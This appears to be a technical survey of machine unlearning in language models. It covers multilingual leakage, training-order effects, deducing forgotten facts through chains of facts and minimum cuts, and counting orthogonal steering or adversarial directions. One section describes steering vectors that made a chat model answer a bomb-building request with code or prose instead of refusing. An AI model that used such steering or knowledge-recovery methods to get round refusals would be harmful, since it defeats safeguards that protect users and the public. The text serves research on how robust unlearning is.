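Skow and colleagues had a practical reason to study overlap, since unlearning in every language takes more resources and does more damage to the model. They tested nine models that had each learned the facts in six languages. After unlearning in English alone, 55% of generated answers still fully leaked the fact and 3% were gibberish. Unlearning in all six languages cut full leaks to 14% but raised gibberish to 17%.

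Their alternative, COVER, picks a few languages to train on so that unlearning should spread to the rest. For each pair of languages, it measures how much more similar the model's activations are for a question and its translation than for the question and the most similar text that isn't its translation. This difference is the margin. A set's score for an untrained language is the highest margin from any language in the set, and COVER averages these scores. Suppose languages A, B and C have margins of (0.50, 0.10), (0.45, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.40) towards two untrained languages. A and B have the highest individual averages, 0.30 and 0.275, but together they still score only 0.30 because B's margins are no higher than A's. A and C together score 0.45 because C has a higher margin towards the second untrained language. A version of COVER that learns from earlier unlearning runs also uses other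 features, such as how unevenly a set covers the remaining languages.

The routes overlap. In tests of Tiny Aya across six languages in varied scripts, unlearning in one language left average residual access of 0.79 in the others, unlearning in two left 0.57, and unlearning in three left 0.38. If each language had its own block, the figure would have stayed near 1.

To test whether strong languages combine well, Skow and colleagues ranked the six languages by how far unlearning in each one alone spread, then unlearned in the top three together. For Qwen, these were English, Spanish and Chinese. In one full set of runs, that trio was the worst of all 20 possible trios, leaving 0.55 in the untrained languages. Arabic, Japanese and Spanish left 0.26, even though Japanese had been the weakest single choice. The comparison is not entirely fair because each trio is tested on a different set of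 untrained languages.

Scoring generated answers in all six languages avoids that problem. For Llama, the three languages that were strongest individually left 32.4% of answers fully leaking, compared with 25.7% for COVER's choice and 28.5% for a set of control trios. For Tiny Aya, the strongest three left 29.8% and COVER's choice left 25.6%. For Qwen, both left 25.2%. So the strongest single languages do not reliably make the best set, although the evidence is firmer for Llama than for Qwen.

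Overlap can also run in only one direction. With GradDiff, Shao and colleagues found that unlearning in English reduced the Bengali score to 0.009, while unlearning in Bengali left the English score at 0.519. Lizzo and Heck tested Llama 3 in English, Spanish, Italian and two scripts of Hindi. After unlearning in English, the model failed *TOFU*'s forgetting test only in native-script Hindi, but after unlearning in native-script Hindi, it failed in the other four. The number of open routes was therefore one or four, depending on the language used for unlearning.

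Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found that unlearning in a language can work well even if the model answers poorly in that language. A Qwen model that had learned facts in Turkish scored 99 on Turkish questions and 11 on English ones, yet unlearning in English cut the Turkish score by 55 points. They suggest that the model can access the knowledge when asked in English but struggles to express it in English. In a model trained in English, asking for English answers to German questions raised the score by 61 points before any unlearning. A route that looks closed when the question and answer are in the same language may therefore be open when the answer is in a different one.

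Xiang and colleagues also reversed the unlearning in several languages at once. They took a fine-tuned model, unlearned a different group of authors from it, and recorded how its activations on English questions changed. Subtracting that change from the original unlearned model's activations as it ran recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, and the English-derived direction also worked, to varying degrees, in the other four languages. Random directions recovered much less. These are upper estimates, because the strength of the intervention was tuned on the forgotten facts. Still, a single change that recovers knowledge in five languages is good evidence that their blocks share a component, and that five open languages need not be five separate routes.

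### The order of earlier training

The number of open wordings can depend on a model's training history as well as on the unlearning method. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.2 three responses to each of 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded ways of complying. They used all six possible training orders, then applied gradient ascent to one of the compliant wordings, the target. In the two orders where the model had learned the target first, both compliant wordings became less likely. In the other four, only the target did. The data and the unlearning method were the same in all six cases, but one model and 40 prompts are too few to establish a rule.

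Yu and colleagues prove a related result for linear regression. Take two models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders, with weights that differ by Δ₀. After t steps of gradient ascent on the forget set, the difference is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k)XᵀX.

Here X holds the k forget-set inputs, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that lies along the forget-set inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. If the growth is 10% per step, that part is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models' predictions move apart, so the models cannot both stay close to a single retain-only model. The proof does not cover language models, but in experiments with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, different training orders led to different results within a few steps of gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO.

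With one exception, unlearning was also slowest when the model had learned the forget set last. The Tensor's models learn their facts immediately before unlearning, so its counts may not apply to knowledge from a model's original training. Its comparison between methods is more reliable, because all three start from the same 81 fine-tuned models.

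## Counting chains of facts that still lead to the answer

A reworded question is still a direct request for the forgotten fact. The fact can also be deduced from related ones, as with Ron and Ginny Weasley and their shared father. Mathematical results about networks can give "independent pathways" an exact meaning for such chains of facts.

### Superficial and deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues write each fact as two objects and the relation between them, for example (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). K is the set of facts a model knows, and R is a set of rules for drawing inferences. One rule is that if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from K under these rules, in one step or many. Suppose an unlearning method removes a set of facts U. It deeply unlearns a target fact k if k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R), meaning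 that the remaining facts no longer imply k. If they still imply k, the unlearning is at best superficial.

Deleting everything the model knows would satisfy this definition, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set. Removing all the facts in such a set blocks every deduction of the target, but keeping any one of them leaves a deduction possible. A target often has several such sets. In the Flores case, removing the target and either the marriage or the identity of Wyatt's father would be enough. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using the minimal set that gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that survive.

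Suppose a method removes four of the five facts in the closest minimal set. Its recall is 0.8, but the target still follows from the remaining facts. If the removed facts blocked every deduction, they would include a complete minimal set, and recall would be 1. Recall below 1 therefore means that at least one deduction still works. Finding the best minimal set is computationally hard, so Wu and colleagues use a random search, and the calculated recall can be slightly too low. For more than half of their facts, the search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets.

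Their test data consist of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on these facts and tried to unlearn 55 of them, one at a time, with four methods. No method reached 0.8 on both measures. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2, where removing most of the support for a single fact (a recall of 0.8) left the model with only 77% of the other facts it had learned from the data. The models retained family relationships less well than biographical facts, probably because family relationships are more like the targets.

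### Uncertain facts and uncertain inferences

Fixed rules work for an invented family, but much real evidence only makes a conclusion likely, and models know some facts better than others. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) account for both in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They take candidate facts from YAGO3-10, a public database of more than a million facts, and ask the model whether each one is true, offering "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as answers. After calibrating the three probabilities, they calculate the entropy H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when the model is certain. A fact counts as known if the model chooses "Yes" and H is at most 1 bit. For example, a "Yes" with probability 0.90 counts if the other two answers have 0.05 each, because H is 0.57 bits, but probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 1.37 bits, which is over the limit.

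Each chain starts at the subject of the target fact and follows known facts for up to three steps towards its object. A second language model reads only the facts on these chains and rates from 0 to 5 how strongly they support the target. Effectiveness is the average relative fall in this rating, so a fall from 4 to 1 scores 0.75.

Wei and colleagues tested 200 targets on each of two models. In most settings, unlearning effectiveness was at least 20% lower than when they tested the target fact alone. In one setting, NPO's effectiveness on Qwen2.5 fell from 0.389 to 0.244. In one case, unlearning left a model uncertain whether the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The second model inferred the forgotten fact from these two. The inference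 is a good guess but not a deduction, since a company can own buildings that other architects designed. A retain-only model would probably support the same guess, so this remaining chain is weak evidence against the unlearning method.

The confidence threshold affects the result in the same way as the threshold for an open route. When Wei and colleagues required more confidence, fewer supporting facts qualified and unlearning looked more effective. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of three PhD students on 50 targets, though the students sometimes missed chains in large collections of facts and the model sometimes missed inferences with several steps. A single rating does not show how many chains support the target, or how many facts someone would have to remove to break them all.

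### Disjoint paths and minimum cuts

If each person or thing is a point and each fact is a line (an edge) joining two points, a chain of facts becomes a path from the subject of the target to its object. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that, for any two points in a finite graph, the largest number of paths between them that share no edge equals the smallest number of edges whose removal cuts every path (Menger's theorem). At least that many edges must be removed because each of these paths must lose an edge of its own, and the theorem guarantees that no more are needed.

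For a forgotten fact, the number of independent pathways can therefore mean the largest number of chains that share no facts with each other. If the theorem applies, this is also the number of further facts that someone would have to remove to break every chain.

Suppose a model has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings but still knows six others: Arthur is the father of Ron, Ginny and Bill, Molly is the mother of Ron and Ginny, and Bill is Ron's brother. Three paths lead from Ron to Ginny:

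- Ron, Arthur, Ginny
- Ron, Molly, Ginny
- Ron, Bill, Arthur, Ginny

The path through Bill and the direct path through Arthur both depend on Arthur being Ginny's father, so at most two of the three paths are disjoint. The minimum cut is also two facts. Removing the facts that Arthur and Molly are Ginny's parents breaks all three paths. Removing the facts that they are Ron's parents would not be enough, because the path through Bill would remain.

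If the model also stores the fact that Bill is Ginny's brother, the number of paths rises from three to five. The number of disjoint paths and the minimum cut both rise from two to three.

### Where the equality fails

Menger's theorem covers every path in a graph, but not every path is a valid inference. Ron is Harry's friend and Harry is Ginny's husband, which connects Ron to Ginny without implying that they are siblings. If such paths are excluded, the largest number of paths that share no facts may not equal the smallest number of facts whose removal breaks every path.

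Suppose the valid chains use the facts {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Any two chains share a fact, so the largest set of disjoint chains contains just one. But removing one fact always leaves the chain made of the other two, so blocking every chain requires removing two facts. Cryptographers create this structure deliberately when they split a secret into three parts so that any two reveal it.

If each chain has at most three facts, the number of facts that must be removed to break every chain is at most three times the largest number of disjoint chains. Removing every fact in a largest possible set of disjoint chains breaks all the chains, because a surviving chain would share no fact with that set and could have been added to it. If the largest set has two chains, between two and six facts must be removed.

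Wei and colleagues limit the length of the chains, but Menger's theorem does not directly extend to paths of limited length, according to a proof by Lovász and co-workers cited in *How quickly can you pack short paths?* (2024). The limit also makes the smallest cut harder to find. Fast algorithms exist for ordinary minimum cuts, but according to *Length-Bounded Cuts* (2019), the problem is NP-hard once the limit is four edges, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A study that counts only short, valid chains should therefore report the number of disjoint chains and the size of the smallest cut separately.

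### Finding the chains and cutting them

Wang and colleagues use minimum cuts to choose what to unlearn. Their method, DUMIC (deep unlearning via minimum inferential cuts), has three stages.

In the search stage, they ask the model for facts about the target's subject and note every person or thing in the reply. They add candidates from the model's intermediate layers using the Jacobian lens, which translates internal activations into words. This can reveal names the model was representing but did not write. For each candidate, they ask the model whether a relation exists, then repeat the process from that candidate until they reach the target's object or the length limit.

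In the pruning stage, Wang and colleagues use a language model to check whether the facts on each path together support the target, and they discard the paths that fail. They also test the original model on each fact with a multiple-choice question that includes "Unknown" as a fifth option.

In its last stage, DUMIC combines the accepted paths into one graph and finds the cut with the lowest total weight. A fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so DUMIC tends to remove facts with lower confidence. Three facts with a confidence of 0.5 weigh 1.5 in total and two with a confidence of 0.9 weigh 1.8, so DUMIC would remove the three. The number of facts in its cut can therefore exceed the number of disjoint paths. The cut may also be larger than necessary because joining the accepted paths can create new paths that are not valid inferences, and the cut has to break those too.

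Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, using facts from the seven Harry Potter novels. For each model they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths, so the counts are higher than for typical facts. The table shows how many paths they found with and without the Jacobian lens.

| Model | Search | Candidate paths | Accepted paths | Targets with an accepted path |
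|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Replies only | 1,018 | 828 | 76% |
| Gemma | Replies and internal states | 2,632 | 1,376 | 93% |
| Qwen | Replies only | 2,407 | 2,218 | 91% |
| Qwen | Replies and internal states | 3,343 | 2,618 | 96% |

The models were the same in both searches, so the extra paths come entirely from the more extensive search. Many of the extra candidates were invalid. On Gemma, 1,614 more candidates yielded only 548 more accepted paths. The second search also lowered the ratio of Qwen's accepted paths to Gemma's from 2.7 to 1.9.

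A third search used a graph of 4,122 relations that Wang and colleagues had extracted from the novels. It found 2,794 accepted paths for Gemma and 3,197 for Qwen, only 1.1 times as many. Most of Qwen's apparent lead may therefore reflect how readily each model outputs facts it has learned. Any such count is a minimum unless researchers estimate how many paths the search missed.

The accepted paths also overlap heavily, so there are far fewer separate routes than paths. Qwen's 2,618 paths involve only about 516 different facts besides the targets. Each target had 26 accepted paths on average, but the cuts added only 136 facts to the forget set, or 1.4 per target. The average cut is probably larger than 1.4, because one fact can be part of the cuts for several targets.

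### Results of cutting

Wang and colleagues compared three forget sets: the 100 targets alone, the targets plus the cuts (236 facts for Qwen and 232 for Gemma), and the targets plus every supporting fact found (616 and 639). In the table, the first number in each cell is their effectiveness score, which is 0 if the chains are as strong as before and 1 if all are broken. The second is the share of nearby facts, excluding the supporting ones, for which the model's answer stayed the same.

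| Model and method | Targets only | Targets and cuts | Targets and all supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.80, 0.89 | 0.93, 0.75 | 0.96, 0.71 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.79, 0.89 | 0.93, 0.78 | 0.97, 0.65 |
| Qwen, SimNPO | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.91, 0.78 | 0.95, 0.65 |
| Qwen, GradDiff | 0.84, 0.87 | 0.94, 0.78 | 0.94, 0.74 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain set | 0.56, 0.95 | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.95, 0.61 |
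| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.55, 0.89 | 0.69, 0.91 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.57, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.90 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Gemma, SimNPO | 0.42, 0.90 | 0.69, 0.91 | 0.81, 0.79 |
| Gemma, GradDiff | 0.11, 0.98 | 0.49, 0.95 | 0.21, 0.94 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain set | 0.39, 0.93 | 0.58, 0.84 | 1.00, 0.20 |

Adding the cuts raised the score in all ten cases. Removing every supporting fact usually raised it further but did more damage. Two of Gemma's perfect scores come from models that changed their answer on every nearby fact and scored zero on a reasoning test. A model that can no longer answer the questions gets a perfect score because a wrong or "Unknown" answer about any fact breaks its chain.

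Part of the improvement comes from training on more examples. In a control experiment on Qwen, Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only forget set to 236 examples. For gradient ascent, this raised the score from 0.799 to 0.871, while using the cuts instead raised it to 0.926. Across the five methods, the larger set accounts for a third to three quarters of the total gain. The rest, between 0.03 and 0.17, comes from choosing the right facts. With every method, the cuts also changed more answers about nearby facts than the enlarged set did.

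Unlearning only the target can even strengthen the chains. When Wang and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole Qwen model, three of the five methods had negative scores, meaning the model had become more confident in the supporting facts. GradDiff had the lowest score, −0.64, but scored 0.55 with the cuts.

The method also worked less well with more targets. The average score on Qwen was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search found a smaller share of the supporting paths for the additional targets, which would leave more paths uncut.

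### Averaging over overlapping paths

The effectiveness score averages over paths, so each path counts as separate evidence even if it shares most of its facts with others. A path's confidence is that of its least certain fact. If that confidence falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the model still answers correctly, the path scores 0.5.

In the Weasley example with six facts, suppose unlearning removes only the fact that Arthur is Ginny's father. This breaks two of the three paths, so the score is 0.67. If it removes only the fact that Molly is Ginny's mother, one path breaks and the score is 0.33. Yet the two models are equally far from deep unlearning, because in each case the target still follows from the remaining facts and removing one more would block it.

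Measuring the minimum cut before and after unlearning would avoid this problem, because it falls from two to one in both cases. It would also show whether any route is left, which an average of 0.67 does not. But the minimum cut ignores the model's confidence, so it needs a threshold for deciding which facts the model still knows.

Both measures assume that a fact is gone when the model fails a question about it. But unlearning may only suppress the facts in a cut, just as it may only suppress the original target, and the model may still reveal them in another language or wording.

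### Chains that run through the forgotten fact

Unlike the chains discussed so far, some multi-step questions depend on the forgotten fact itself. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model made to forget Stephen King. It may fail to name the author of *The Shining*, but still name him when asked who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. The second question also requires the link from the book to its author, which the model seemed to have lost. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the model still stores that link, and removing other facts would not erase it.

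Shah and colleagues build their questions from the original model's answers about a person, so the questions test what that model knew. Their analysis of activations suggests that direct questions mostly use a dominant internal pathway, which unlearning disrupts, while multi-step questions use other pathways that often remain intact.

Chains are only one way to combine facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* tests six forms of reasoning, including elimination (A or B, not A, therefore B) and backward reasoning (if A then B, not B, therefore not A). One of its methods subtracts from a model's weights the change that further training on the forget set would produce. On Llama 3.1, this reduced accuracy by 63.5% on chains, 34.9% on elimination and 27.6% on backward reasoning. Three other methods, including RMU, caused more forgetting on elimination than on chains in the same model. Counting only chains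 can therefore miss other routes to the answer that remain open. The size of the differences between forms is uncertain, because the percentages are not corrected for guessing, which may be easier in some forms than in others.

For each fact from the public database Wikidata, *GONE* includes paraphrases, an inverse question (such as which country has a given city as its capital) and questions with two or three steps. Its Knowledge Connectivity Score is the average overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones across all of these questions. On Llama 3, NPO lowered this score by 0.18, and NEDS, a method that *GONE* introduces, lowered it by 0.52. NEDS combines NPO on the target with ordinary training on ten neighbouring facts, so that the model retains them.

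We can count open routes by converting *GONE*'s results for each kind of question to residual access. The figures below treat zero overlap as the retain-only level, since no retain-only model is available.

| Model and method | Direct | Paraphrase | Inverse | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, NPO | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3, NEDS | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
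| Mistral, NEDS | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.10, NPO leaves all four kinds of route open on Llama 3, and the other three combinations of method and model leave only the inverse question open. On Mistral, NEDS leaves that route wider open than NPO does. An average over all the questions would hide this, because there are fewer inverse questions than paraphrases or questions with several steps.

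*GONE*'s probability measurements suggest that NEDS hides knowledge instead of removing it, although the paper concludes the opposite, partly because the model does not refuse to answer. After NEDS, the average probability Llama 3 assigned to the correct answer fell only from 0.943 to 0.786 on direct questions and from 0.882 to 0.753 on questions with several steps. The model's written answers to the direct questions had no overlap with the correct ones, yet it still rated the correct ones as likely, as one would expect if the knowledge were suppressed.

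## Counting directions and measuring the dimension of the inputs that work

Vectors added to a model's activations vary continuously, unlike wordings and chains of facts, so measuring them takes geometry instead of a plain count. One can either count the working directions that are all at right angles to each other or measure the dimension of the set of inputs that work. Researchers developed both methods for image classifiers, and the results of both are easy to mistake for a count of separate mechanisms.

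### Orthogonal directions in image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many different alterations work for a single image. They used pictures of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, so each picture is a point in a 784-dimensional space. They looked for mutually orthogonal changes, of length at most 5, that each fooled the network.

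Their method starts from the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the network's error fastest. Vectors at an acute angle to the gradient also raise the error, but more slowly. Tramèr and colleagues therefore built sets of orthogonal vectors, all at the same acute angle to the gradient, and tested whether each one fooled the network. They found an average of 44.28 directions per picture that did, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable pictures. Of the 44.28, an average of 24.87 also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the successful directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time, so the directions span a connected region.

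The count depends heavily on the search method. Another method, which searched only the region around each picture where the network is exactly linear, found an average of 2.58 directions instead of 44.28. The count also depends on the type of network. With two convolutional networks, which process small patches of the picture at a time, the gradient-based method found 15.18 directions on the first, of which only 2.24 carried over to the second.

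### When the search finds nothing

A count of zero is harder to interpret than a high one. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) repeated the count on Inception v3, a classifier of ordinary photographs, and on a version that Kurakin and co-workers had earlier defended by including adversarial examples in its training. They searched for up to 100 orthogonal directions around each of 500 correctly classified photographs. For the undefended model, 30% of the photographs had more than 50 working directions. For the defended model, when the limit on the change to each pixel was at least 10 of its 256 levels, about 80% of the photographs had none and most of the others had 90 or more.

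The photographs with a count of zero were still vulnerable to attack. The defence had made the error surface curve sharply around each photograph, so the gradient measured there no longer pointed towards the misclassified inputs nearby, an effect known as gradient masking. The defended model misclassified 22.0% of unaltered photographs and 26.6% after an attack that took one step along the gradient, which makes it look robust. When the attack took a small random step before measuring the gradient, the error rose to 64.8%. Alterations computed on a different, undefended model gave an error of 36.3%, also higher than the one-step attack on the model's own gradient.

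Unlearning could hide gradients in the same way, since it also trains a model to behave differently on particular inputs. If a gradient-based search finds no direction that restores a forgotten answer, the search is worth repeating from randomly shifted starting points, and directions computed on the model before unlearning are worth trying too.

Tramèr and colleagues also corrected the geometry in this second paper. The changes that work form something more like a cone than a subspace, because a subspace would include a change of length zero, which has no effect on the model's output. The cone's width depends on the permitted step size, so a count of directions needs a stated step size, just as a count of open routes needs a stated threshold.

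### Eight hundred ways to make a model write code

Jacob G-W (2024) counted orthogonal steering vectors in the language model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat and reported the result in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*. A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat has 2,048 activations per token at each layer, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal.

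The experiment began with a vector that, when added at layer 8, made the model write Python code. The model would normally refuse when asked how to build a bomb, but with the vector it defined a Python class called "Bomb". Jacob G-W then trained a new vector to produce the same activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens. After each training step, the algorithm removed any component of the new vector along the original vector or those it had already found. Repeating the training produced more vectors, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

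The search produced 1,558 vectors before their lengths fell to zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python. The 893rd produced something like JavaScript, and the 894th produced a partial refusal followed by fragments of code. From about the 1,032nd, most vectors made the model either refuse or comply with the harmful request in ordinary prose, and from about the 1,300th it mostly refused. Jacob G-W compared the model's next-token probabilities under each new vector with those under the original, and the probabilities matched closely up to about the 700th vector but erratically after that.

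The original vector had a length of 7, but the new ones needed a length of about 20. When Jacob G-W shrank some of them to 7, the model refused as usual.

Jacob G-W offered two explanations, without much confidence in either. One is that models store common features redundantly. Models represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, so a model might keep several directions for something as common as code and use whichever interferes least with the rest of the text. If so, rarer behaviours should have fewer directions. The probability comparison seemed to confirm this for two other vectors, one that made the model answer as an alien species and one that made it write science problems, but a later comment reported about 800 working vectors for each of these too, which removes most of the support.

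The other explanation is that the vectors are artificial and push the activations to values that never occur on ordinary text, much as adversarial examples do with images. The vectors are very long, which fits this, but the search didn't penalize length, so shorter ones might also work. The vectors also worked on other prompts, which is some evidence against this explanation.

### Orthogonal vectors can share a cause

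A set of 800 orthogonal vectors need not be 800 different things, although both explanations assume it is. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, but each has a component of 1 along the first axis. If only that axis affects the behaviour, both vectors work for the same reason.

The same can happen with many vectors in many dimensions. Suppose a single direction d of length 1 is responsible for the behaviour, and v₁, …, vₙ are orthogonal vectors of length 1. Suppose also that each has a cosine of at least δ with d, where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The squared components of d along orthogonal directions cannot add up to more than the squared length of d, which is 1. Therefore

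nδ² ≤ (d·v₁)² + … + (d·vₙ)² ≤ 1, so n ≤ 1/δ².

Tramèr and colleagues prove this bound and show how to build a set of vectors that reaches it, as long as the space has enough dimensions. In three dimensions, for example, the diagonal d = (1, 1, 1)/√3 has a cosine of 0.577 with each of the three axes, and 1/0.577² = 3.

For 800 vectors, the largest possible δ is 1/√800, or about 0.035, an angle of 88 degrees. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction typically has a magnitude of about 1/√2,048, or 0.022. A single direction is therefore enough to produce a count in the hundreds, because each of the 800 vectors would need a cosine with the code direction only 1.6 times the typical magnitude for a random vector.

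The bound has an equivalent form that shows what the count measures. A step of length ε along a vector changes the model's error, or the log-probability of an answer, by roughly ε × ‖g‖ × cosine, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. If the behaviour requires a change of at least γ, the cosine must be at least γ/(ε‖g‖), and so

n ≤ (ε‖g‖/γ)².

(The 2017 paper prints the ratio upside down when it applies the bound, but its lemma leads to this form.)

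The margin, γ/‖g‖, is the length of the shortest step that works in the best direction. The maximum count is therefore the square of the ratio of the permitted step to the margin. Doubling the permitted step quadruples the maximum count, even though the model hasn't changed.

Suppose a step of length 1 in the best direction restores a forgotten answer, and the experimenter allows steps of length 20. Then up to 400 orthogonal directions will work. If a stronger unlearning method raises the margin to 2, the limit falls to 100. The same single direction still restores the answer and only needs a longer step, so the drop from 400 to 100 does not mean that the method closed 300 routes. When this account holds, reporting the margin itself is simpler and clearer.

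### Does one direction explain the 800 vectors?

The lengths of the vectors are consistent with a single code direction. If 800 orthogonal vectors of length 20 all work because of one direction, the component of each along that direction can be as large as 20 × 0.035, or 0.71. Shrinking a vector to length 7 reduces the component to 0.25, which would explain why the shortened vectors failed. The original vector worked at length 7, so it would need a cosine of about 0.10 with the code direction to have a component of 0.71. That is plausible, because the method that produced it selects for large effects of any kind, not for code in particular. If this account is right, some vector with a length of only about 0.7 should make the model write code, which is easy to test.

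People discussing the post worked towards this account through several corrections. One commenter suggested that each vector might have a cosine of 0.3 with a true code direction, and that a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of such vectors. Another replied that at 0.3 the limit is 23 nearly orthogonal vectors, however many dimensions there are, and estimated that 800 vectors would need a cosine of 0.05 or less. Both figures are too high because the calculation drops a factor of two. For exactly orthogonal vectors, the limit at a cosine of 0.3 is 11 vectors, and 800 vectors would need a cosine of 0.035 or less. The first commenter accepted the point about cosines but noted that a longer vector can have a large component along the code direction even if its cosine is small.

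Combining the vectors is a further test. Jacob G-W first found that the average of 20 coding vectors made the model refuse, the average of three made it comply in prose, and the average of two gave a mixture of code and refusal. The vectors therefore seemed not to combine, as if each worked in its own way. But the average of n orthogonal vectors of length a has a length of only a/√n. The average of eight vectors of length 20 thus has a length of about 7, at which even a single vector fails. After a commenter pointed this out, Jacob G-W scaled the averages back up to the original length, and the model wrote code again. Results for the other behaviours were less consistent. For instance, the rescaled science-problem vectors sometimes produced problems and sometimes harmful answers.

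Success after rescaling is what we would expect if the vectors share a direction, since adding them strengthens what they have in common. If each of 20 vectors has a cosine of 0.035 with the code direction, their sum has a cosine of √20 × 0.035 = 0.16. The success is also evidence against another commenter's idea that each vector stands for a different token common in code, because the sum of vectors for different tokens would not necessarily stand for any token.

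However, the simplest version of the account does not explain why the average of 20 vectors failed before rescaling. Averaging leaves the component along the code direction unchanged, so if only that component mattered, the short average would have worked as well as a single vector of full length. The model's response must also depend on something else, such as the total length of the vector.

The simple version also implies that about one random vector in 18 should make the model write code at length 20, because that fraction has a cosine of at least 0.035 with any given direction in 2,048 dimensions. That rate seems far too high. A single direction probably explains much of the count, but the model does not respond to it in a purely linear way.

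Another commenter found that the different coding vectors produced very similar activations at layer 16, while random vectors produced activations with little in common. The search had trained the coding vectors to have this effect, but the comparison used a different prompt, about feeding a cat. Hundreds of vectors that are orthogonal at layer 8 therefore lead to nearly the same state eight layers later. Counting pathways at layer 16 instead would give a number close to one. An unlearning method that blocked the shared state there would close all 800 routes, while blocking a single vector at layer 8 would leave the other 799 open.

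*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same ambiguity more systematically, in two models and for five traits. Many geometrically different vectors changed the models' behaviour in the same way, and neither different prompts nor different extraction methods could single out the true one. The paper concludes that a vector's effect on behaviour does not by itself show that it represents a particular concept. For the same reason, counting such vectors cannot show how many representations of the concept there are. Testing whether one of two orthogonal directions still works after the other is ablated requires a separate experiment.

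### Measuring dimension with random slices

The alternative to counting directions is to measure the dimension of the whole set of inputs that produce the behaviour. This set may be curved and may have no simple description, but one can estimate its dimension from how often random cuts through the space meet it.

Suppose the inputs are points in a three-dimensional room and the working inputs form a long, thin wire. A random straight line through the room will almost certainly miss the wire, but a random plane will cut it. The wire's dimension is the room's dimension minus that of the smallest slice that reliably hits the wire, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. If the working inputs form a large flat sheet, a random line is enough to hit it, so the sheet's dimension is 3 − 1 = 2. If only a single point works, even a random plane misses it and the slice has to be the whole room, so the point's dimension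 is 3 − 3 = 0. In general, a slice and a target usually meet when their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space.

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, applied this idea to image classifiers. Each slice consists of the inputs

X = X₀ + θM,

where X₀ is a starting image, the rows of M are d random orthogonal directions, and θ is a list of d numbers that the experimenter can adjust. They chose a starting image from a different class, then adjusted θ to make the network as confident as possible that the image belonged to the target class. They repeated this ten times for each value of d with new slices, and recorded the value d* at which the network's confidence reached 50%. The estimated dimension is D − d*, where D is the dimension of the input space.

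The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so D = 3,072. For a well-trained network, the region for each class had more than 3,000 dimensions. Fewer than 72 dimensions are therefore enough for a random slice to contain an image that the network confidently classifies as a frog, whether or not it looks like one to a person.

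The estimate barely changed when Fort and colleagues retrained the network from a new random start. It was higher for networks with more training data and lower for networks trained on shuffled labels. When they averaged the predictions of several independently trained networks, d* rose roughly in proportion to the number of networks, at least for small numbers, because an image had to work on all of them. An input that has to restore many forgotten facts at once would probably also need a larger slice than one that has to restore a single fact, so the two dimensions would not be comparable.

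The slice size d* is more informative than the dimension D − d* for comparing models. If one network needs a slice of 20 dimensions and another needs 60, the second is three times as hard to reach, but the dimensions are almost the same, at 3,052 and 3,012.

### Dimension also depends on distance and step size

The simple rule about adding dimensions holds exactly for infinite flat sets such as lines and planes. For bounded regions, Fort and colleagues use an effective dimension that depends on how wide the region looks from the starting point. A solid ball in D-dimensional space has D dimensions in the ordinary sense, but a random slice can easily miss it if the ball is small and far away. When D is large, a ball of radius r whose centre is at distance R has an effective dimension of about D × (r/R)². In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a ball with r/R = 0.5 has an effective dimension of about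 1,024, and moving it twice as far away reduces that to about 256. The effective dimension therefore depends on the working region's size and distance as well as its shape, so it falls if unlearning only pushes the region further away.

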